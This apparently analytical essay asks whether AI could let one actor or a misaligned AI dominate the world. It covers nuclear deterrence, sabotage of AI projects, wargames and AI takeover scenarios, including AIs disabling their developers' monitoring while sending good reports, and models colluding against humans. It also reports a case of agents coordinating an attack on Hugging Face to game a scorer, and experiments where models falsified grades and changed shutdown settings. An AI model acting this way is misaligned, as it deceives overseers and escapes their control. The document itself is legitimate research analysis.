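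The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as evidence also suggest that savings would be much less than a hundredfold. Research and administration make up between about half and 70% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and any further savings would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale argues that parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing that go into them. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish a hundredfold reduction.

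On the other hand, a rich enough attacker could win even if he had to spend much more than his rival. If his economy were 20 times as large, he could afford to spend ten dollars for each of the rival's. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of AI, has similarly argued in interviews that a country whose robots build more robots could eventually overwhelm a nuclear deterrent through industrial scale. The military argument therefore depends on the economic one and is subject to the same uncertainties.

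Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that deterrence will probably survive. They agree that AI could help to find mobile launchers, since armies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can look at. Submarines are much harder to find, because the ocean is vast, noisy and nearly opaque to radar. Defenders can also counter expensive sensors cheaply by hiding launchers under netting, building dummies or driving faster, and they don't need AI as good as the attacker's to do this. Edward Geist of RAND, an American research organisation, has argued that AI may be as useful for deceiving sensors as for interpreting them.

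The attacker also can't rehearse the whole plan. He could test each part separately, but he would find out whether the parts worked together only by launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe the report.

Missile defence has been a poor investment so far. Winter-Levy mentions that the United States could spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates the cost of Golden Dome, the planned American system, at $1.2 trillion. The gap between these figures suggests that the price is very uncertain.

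The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion, because it depends on whether the attacker improves faster than his rivals can adapt. The Soviet navy adapted slowly during the Cold War, and for some years the US Navy tracked its submarines quite well, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Interceptors in orbit and sensors across the ocean would take years to build, and everyone would see them. But rivals might not see a sudden improvement in how a country analyses data it already collects, so they would not know they needed to adapt.

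If progress continues at the pace of recent decades, I expect the defenders to keep up. China is already adapting. According to US Defense Department reports that Kristensen and Korda cite, its satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three or four minutes. It has also loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. There is hardly any evidence on whether defenders could keep up if progress were many times faster.

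A government that fears a disarming strike may adapt in dangerous ways, such as letting junior officers decide to launch, or launching in response to a warning that turns out to be false. Even a failed attempt to gain this kind of dominance could therefore cause a nuclear war.

### Who is being deterred?

Most of this analysis assumes that the attacker is an ordinary government. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to rule the world. Winter-Levy thinks its leaders held back partly because they didn't want another war or a reputation as aggressors, and didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Someone who had taken power with an army of obedient machines would have less reason to care what the public tolerated, and no officer could refuse his orders. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore weak evidence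 about what he would do.

A dictator might also accept more damage than an elected leader would. Many academics believe that a strike that destroys 90% of Russia's or China's weapons is pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long been closer to damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A dictator in a deep bunker might find that view attractive.

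If a misaligned AI system were in charge, it might not value the cities at all. Threatening to kill millions of people deters only an attacker who wants or needs them alive. The AI would still need power stations, chip factories and data centres, which are large, fragile and hard to hide. It would therefore have something to lose in a nuclear war, though it might not if it had built protected or widely scattered replacements.

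An attacker who wanted to kill everyone rather than rule them would still have to reach everyone. In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) considered whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They doubted that even a full nuclear war would kill everyone, because people are so numerous, widely dispersed and adaptable. A disease could spread further, but isolated groups might survive it, and the AI would then have to find them. Gases that heated the whole planet would have the widest reach. The researchers couldn't rule out extinction by disease or climate change, though either would require an AI to act on an enormous scale for a long time and keep working without people to maintain it.

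### Coercion without a disarming strike

A ruler who couldn't disarm his rivals might still try to coerce them, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that nuclear weapons limit how far he could go. Among nuclear powers, the side that cares more about an issue can often prevail over the stronger side because it will run a greater risk of war, and nobody cares more about a country's survival than its own government. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea, but neither Russia nor North Korea gives way on anything it considers vital.

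The threats that won oil concessions in Venezuela would therefore be much less useful against a nuclear power. But nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. In 2025 Ukraine, which has none, damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers with drones and reduced the fleet from about 67 to about 60. That year India also struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both governments then took care not to escalate. A patient attacker might wear down an arsenal in steps each too small to be worth a nuclear war. The victim would have to recognize the pattern and set a limit on what it would tolerate before it lost too many weapons.

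About 190 states have no nuclear weapons, and some of those have no nuclear-armed ally. A ruler with the best AI and a third of the world's military spending might come to dominate many of these while leaving the nuclear powers alone. But the eight nuclear powers other than the United States have over 40% of the world's people. Even with a vast empire, he would still have to deal with several nuclear powers that he could not conquer.

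### Sabotaging the leader first

States might act before a rival could disarm them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival that was about to turn a lead in AI into dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics.

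The case for deterring a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, starts from the premise that a state with sole control of it could probably invent weapons that would defeat everyone else. Other governments could not trust that state's promises, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and mild disruption, go on to serious cyber attacks, and finally destroy the data centres. The main trigger Hendrycks and Khoja suggest is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from rushing ahead.

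MAIM stops a dangerous AI project beforehand, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. The states of ancient China fell to Qin because they could not stay united, but MAIM doesn't need a coalition, since one capable government might be able to cripple an AI project alone. MAIM may therefore be a bigger obstacle to the two-step version of the argument from coups than traditional balancing is.

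Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing another country's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that such deterrence requires a stage of progress that outsiders can monitor, and that stopping the work at that stage must prevent smarter-than-human AI. David Abecassis objects that recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on inspections and on earlier warning signs.

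A secret coup would make an AI project even harder for rivals to monitor. Spies may be able to count the chips in a data centre, but they would struggle to discover that the AI running on them was secretly loyal to Dr Reeves. A rival might tolerate an American project that seemed to be under the control of Congress and the courts, and learn otherwise only when it was nearly too late. An open seizure of power, however, would alert every foreign government that something was wrong.

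Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter any state. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, losing the project is worth 0, and sabotage works 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 20 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the state should race.

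Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing has other drawbacks, because the government would have to protect its data centres, which would slow it down, and its defiance would justify harsher measures. If these drawbacks added up to more than 20 in the example, stopping would be better. The sabotage can also succeed without deterring anyone, as long as it keeps destroying the projects. People in other countries need nobody to gain dominance, whether because governments are afraid to race or because their computers no longer work.

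In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, so neither country may be able to gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, sabotage is less necessary, but capturing the leading country is also less useful to anyone who wants to rule the world. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

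Sabotage could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues worry about attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. But they blame the race for this danger and say their proposal would reduce it.

Some RAND researchers would prefer to make falling behind in AI less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI systems and the industries around them more resilient, drawing on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends restraint on both sides. A country confident that it could survive its rival reaching superintelligence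 first would have less reason to attack. If such resilience is possible, capturing the leading state would be worth much less to a would-be world ruler. But nobody knows whether a country could withstand weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent.

### What people do in exercises

States with superintelligent AI have never fought a war, so researchers have asked people to act such wars out. The longest-running exercise is probably Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies and choose what to research and which policies to adopt as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years.

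The facilitators report that races between teams tended to be destabilising, and that cooperation between countries was important for avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements during play but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity also mattered a lot, which fits Davidson's worry about copying, since a lead isn't worth much if others can steal it. These findings are the facilitators' impressions of recurring patterns, so we can't infer from them how often a real race would end in one country's dominance.

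The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Participants play the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI company and the AI systems. Giving the AI its own player is useful because people who play governments tend to treat it as equipment until it does something they didn't order.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises concentrate on a single crisis. In one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", players act as senior American officials after a destructive cyber attack. They must decide how to respond before they know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. A government in this position might retaliate against the wrong country, which would suit an AI that wanted its opponents to fight each other.

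Games are good at revealing confusion before a crisis, such as disagreement among experienced officials about who has the authority to shut down a data centre. Players can also find moves that the designers never thought of. But the designers have to decide whether an AI can find a submarine or break into a missile command system, so playing the game can't answer those questions. If the rules wrongly allow an AI to disarm Russia, all 43 games contain the same error.

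The players' choices are uncertain evidence too. Losing Chicago in an exercise harms no one, so a player may take risks that a real president wouldn't, or give up sooner than people defending their own families. These exercises also mostly begin with existing governments in charge. Testing the two-step version of the argument would require an exercise that begins the morning after a coup in Washington, with separate teams in Moscow, Beijing, Delhi and Paris deciding whether to make a deal with the new ruler, sabotage his data centres or send their submarines to sea.

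## The same AI inside many states: scenarios and deployed systems

Deterrence and balancing both assume that governments still control their own forces. But if many armies used the same AI system, or several that cooperated, to plan operations and steer drones, someone who gave the AI a hidden loyalty could take control of all those armies. A single failure could also cripple them all.

The strongest reply to the scaling problem is that the same AI could operate inside many states, which would supply the shared apparatus that the world has lacked so far. This could happen if many armies depended on one supplier, or if the AIs of rival suppliers colluded. An AI that controlled no army might also win over governments one at a time, with offers and threats.

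### One supplier for many armies

In 2023, Carl Shulman described an extreme case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Developers train, monitor and restrict AI systems with software that runs on ordinary servers. In Shulman's scenario, the AIs hack those servers and disable the controls, while their developers keep getting good reports. The AIs then wait while governments that distrust one another build automated factories and armies as fast as they can, with AI doing much of the design work. Eventually a government gives its army an order and the army doesn't obey.

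Rivalry between states usually makes them harder to capture together, but it helps AIs that are deployed in all of them. Shulman thinks a country that was a year or two ahead could put off building a robot army that might overthrow it, but might go ahead once others got close. A tight race would hinder a dictator trying to rule the world from one captured state, but it would not stop AIs that were already inside every army.

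Patel doubted that anyone would give one system control of all the robots. Shulman answered that AIs would have designed the robots' software too, and would have built weaknesses into it from the start. Patel then brought up Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. In a lecture published in 1984, Thompson explained how a compiler, the program that turns the code programmers write into working software, could secretly add a back door to other programs without leaving a trace in that code. But a trick like this affects only the people who use the tool, and Shulman's scenario assumes from the start that all the world's AIs have turned against their owners.

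If only one supplier's AI is disloyal, much more has to go right for it to subdue many states. Most of the armies that matter must use the AI, and it must operate weapons or pass on orders, since an AI that only drafts reports can mislead officers but can't attack them. The hidden loyalty has to survive each customer's testing and retraining, and copies in different countries have to act at about the same time. A government can refuse to buy the AI, bar it from controlling weapons, or keep older equipment that works without it.

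It is easier to imagine the same AI failing in many states at once than serving one conqueror in all of them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in a few hours and grounded airlines on several continents. China and Russia were barely affected, because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. A similar fault in military software might ground the drones of 20 countries in one morning. But the fault wouldn't give anyone control of the drones, so it would help a conqueror only if he had forces that didn't depend on the same software.

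The main militaries don't currently share an AI supplier. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Chinese military procurement notices from 2025 repeatedly name DeepSeek. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral, a French developer, and the German company Helsing makes AI for drones and fighter aircraft.

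American software reaches many allied armies through NATO, which in 2025 bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The US military already used Maven to combine intelligence and pick out possible targets. Even if one American system came to run all the forces of the United States, Britain and France, it would control less than half of the world's usable nuclear warheads. The rest belong to six other states, of which at least Russia, China and North Korea would be very unlikely to hand over their weapons to it.

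Different countries' AI systems may share components even when their names differ. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Ukraine has found processors from the American company Nvidia in Russian drones. The odds of several states being seized at once depend mainly on common causes, and a flaw in such a widely used component could be one. It is much less clear whether a hidden loyalty in a model would survive retraining by a suspicious foreign army.

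Armies also keep their most sensitive networks off the internet. A disloyal AI on such a network couldn't receive instructions from copies abroad, so it would have to judge when to act from whatever its operators showed it. Two copies could reach different conclusions, and one that acted a week early would alert every other customer. Isolation makes a simultaneous takeover much harder, but it doesn't rule out a takeover altogether, because software updates still have to reach the network.

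### Copies that acted together

There is now some evidence about whether copies of an AI would join forces without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability using tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, describes what happened next, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions.

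OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some of their tasks were impossible because the test included targets that nobody could break into in the required way. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. More than 50 were doing so within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

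The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and many of the agents that accepted them passed parts on to others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and recruiters pressured agents that had little time left. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

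At least one agent refused because it considered the attack malicious. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

An agent with an impossible task was going to fail anyway, so it risked little by joining, unlike an officer who joins a coup. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of what copies would do if joining were risky. Still, some agents did give up their own chances for the group, which the Iraqi and Syrian Ba'athists never managed to do for each other.

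Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model and about 5% were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So two models cooperated, but they had the same developer, similar tasks and a common obstacle in the scorer, and they ran on connected computers. Copies serving India's generals and Pakistan's would have opposite instructions and no obvious way to talk to each other. The investigators mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, but that isn't evidence that agents from rival companies have worked together.

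The agents also came nowhere near controlling a state. They attacked one company, and by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they still had no general way to fool the scorer. A large share of them had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators couldn't establish why. The details are somewhat uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

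Copies of an AI model don't always favour each other. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a game in which AI models contribute points to a common pool. Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by at most four points. Most models instructed to think of the group contributed less when told this, while most of those instructed to be selfish contributed more.

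### A deal between American and Chinese AIs

If armies keep buying AI from different developers, a taker using the parallel route needs those developers' AIs to cooperate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings, is the best-known account of how they might. In the darker ending, an oversight committee at a fictional American company votes 6–4 to keep using an AI called Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against its developers. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. By early 2028, Agent-5 advises most of the US government's senior officials.

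China's best AI, DeepCent-2, guesses what Agent-5 is doing, since it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have somewhat different goals but agree to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

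In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the build-up. Their AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain why the AIs wouldn't have to trust each other. Each side replaces its old AI gradually and checks that the other side is doing the same. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, the new AI already runs 30% of that side's computers and will fight back. Human governments have never been able to make promises this binding. But the method requires both AIs to know how to build a successor that reliably keeps an agreement, which the scenario assumes they do.

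The scenario avoids the scaling problem partly by reducing the number of states that matter. Europe, India, Israel and Russia demand a pause in 2027, but they have no comparable AI, and two years later they can only watch the build-up. The AIs therefore need to capture only two governments from the inside, because those two are strong enough to subdue the rest. The scenario combines the parallel version of the argument with the two-step version.

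People could have stopped Agent-4 at several points. Two changed votes on the committee would have taken it out of use. China offered large concessions in return for a pause, and the president turned them down because America was winning. Generals in both countries accepted an AI's account of what the enemy was building. Officers don't always trust computer warnings. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed only five of them. Military leaders who have relied on an AI for months and found it right every time might be less sceptical.

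A national model wouldn't protect a country if the model itself were disloyal. China has its own supplier in both of the scenario's endings, and in both its AI bargains without China's knowledge. In the happier ending, the American AI obeys a small committee of people, but China's AI is still misaligned, and the United States offers China's AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

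In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group, two American competitors are only a month behind the leading company. A deal among AIs is harder to keep secret when it has more parties. If each AI had an independent 20% chance of reporting the plot to its owners, two AIs would keep it secret 64% of the time, and five only 33% of the time. An AI might well report a plot, because its owners would then have more reason to trust it with power.

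### Experiments with rival developers' models

Researchers have begun to test whether models from different developers cooperate, mostly in games and simulated markets. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), AI models set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. The models came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek and couldn't communicate. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times and measured collusion on a scale where 0% means the profits of ordinary competition and 100% those of a monopoly.

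Markets in which all four firms used Anthropic's Claude reached 79% of the extra profit, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Markets run by OpenAI's GPT got none of it, because their prices rose too high and never settled. Mixing models made a market significantly less collusive than the average single-model market only when each firm used a different developer's model. Two GPT firms out of four were enough to keep prices from settling, so one erratic model can spoil an arrangement that the others would have kept.

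The models in Lee's markets were told to maximise profit and nobody had forbidden high prices, so they weren't disobeying anyone. Lee also summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who forbade collusion in some of their tests. They used models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and compared pairs from the same developer with pairs from different developers, in 90 runs for each set of rules. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched pairs. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but enforcing the rule from outside did. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing rival developers' AIs cooperating against instructions.

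In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether AI models would choose to conspire. In a bluffing card game and an apple-harvesting game, they offered 12 models a secret message channel or secret hints to share with a partner of their choice. They described the offer as unfair to the other players and left the models free to decline. Ten of the 12 accepted both kinds of offer at least 98% of the time.

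Some of the alliances were between models from different companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its partner for the hints, and 97% of these offers led to a working alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused every time, so only 3% and 5% of their hint offers, respectively, led to an alliance. A single loyal AI could block a conspiracy if the others needed it, though real conspirators would presumably learn to ask a different AI.

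That loyalty was fragile. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the message channel every time and the hints about half the time. Four newer models also refused the openly unfair offer and accepted the neutral one. A disloyal AI recruiting partners is unlikely to describe its plan as unfair, so a model that refuses to join an obvious plot might still join one that looks like ordinary cooperation.

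In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), models from several developers protected another AI from shutdown without being asked. They falsified its grades, changed shutdown settings or copied its files elsewhere, at rates of up to 99%. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same tendency in five models, though one model's rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the replication replaced the AI with a human employee who was about to lose his job, the four models tested this way protected him about as much. So the experiments don't show any special solidarity among AIs. A model that protects whoever it has worked with might even side with the officers it serves.

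Developers can train some of this behaviour away. *PROVE* (2026) reports that ten models colluded in between 14% and 85% of episodes in one test environment, and that training on fewer than 200 interactions cut another model's rate to 1%. A state that trains its own military AI could do something similar, but only against the kinds of collusion it has thought of, and a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere.

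Models also differ a lot in how cooperative they are. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8–57%. An AI planning a joint takeover would have to guess what its partners would do, and a wrong guess would have far worse consequences than in the game.

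### Winning states over one at a time

An AI might not need to be inside any army if governments were willing to deal with it. Shulman told Patel how an AI that had escaped its developers' control might bargain with countries that were falling behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China. A country would provide workers, factories and data centres in exchange for technology to help it catch up. It could check some of the benefits immediately, and it would know that another government might accept if it refused.

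The AI might also make threats. Shulman thinks that an AI able to produce a disease that could kill most people would have the bargaining power of a nuclear state. Governments would hesitate to bomb its data centres, even if they knew it was misbehaving. He calls this only a starting position, which could deter attacks but wouldn't be enough to take over the world. The AI might also threaten leaders personally, or spare those who surrendered.

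Patel assumes only that the AI is at least as good at bargaining as the most effective human politicians and has more information about the people it deals with, not that it could talk anyone into anything. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who convinced segregationist senators for decades that he was on their side and then, as president, passed the civil rights laws they hated. As in the conquest of Mexico, people might do much of the work of subduing others. The AI might need fewer allies than Cortés did, because it could make each of them much stronger.

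Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, and that treating its partners well afterwards might cost it so little that they would find the promise believable. A simple game shows why even a sensible government might be tempted. Suppose that two lagging states each receive an offer, and that the numbers show how good each outcome is for one of them:

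| | The other state refuses | The other state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| This state refuses | 6 | 1 |
| This state accepts | 8 | 3 |

Whatever the other state does, this one gains 2 by accepting. Both may therefore accept and end up with 3 each, although they could have had 6 each by refusing. But if other powers would discover a deal and impose a penalty worth 3, accepting would be worth only 5 if the other state refuses and 0 if it accepts, so both should refuse. Much therefore depends on whether anyone could detect such a deal in time. Large data centres and robot factories are hard to hide, but their owner could claim they were an ordinary national project.

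The bargaining route requires the AI to survive outside its developers' control long enough to negotiate. The AI also needs a partner that wants its help and has enough electricity, chips and industry to use it. North Korea might be willing but has little of these, while China has plenty but also has its own AI companies. After the first deal, the AI must become strong enough to protect its partner before other states act, and then repeat the process elsewhere.

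A government could refuse the first offer, or take the technology and then switch the AI off. It would control the power supply and the buildings for some time, and it could tell the other great powers, which would probably reward it. It would lose these options once the AI's robots ran the power stations and guarded the buildings. A ruler might think he was using the AI to gain power and discover too late that it controlled him, as Mir Jafar did with the East India Company in Bengal.

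Patel also asked about popular resistance, since the Taliban had outlasted an enemy with far better technology. Shulman answered that the Americans in Afghanistan had held back for ethical and political reasons, and that an AI could watch everyone through the microphones and cameras in billions of phones. If he is right, a deal with a government could also give the AI control over its people. But the government would first have to surrender, and none is known to have made such a deal.

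A state's own AI does little to protect it if its leaders want to make a deal. It might help leaders who are unsure, because a loyal AI could examine the offer and warn them what they were giving away. They would still have to believe the warning and decide that being behind their rivals was better than depending on a partner they couldn't control.
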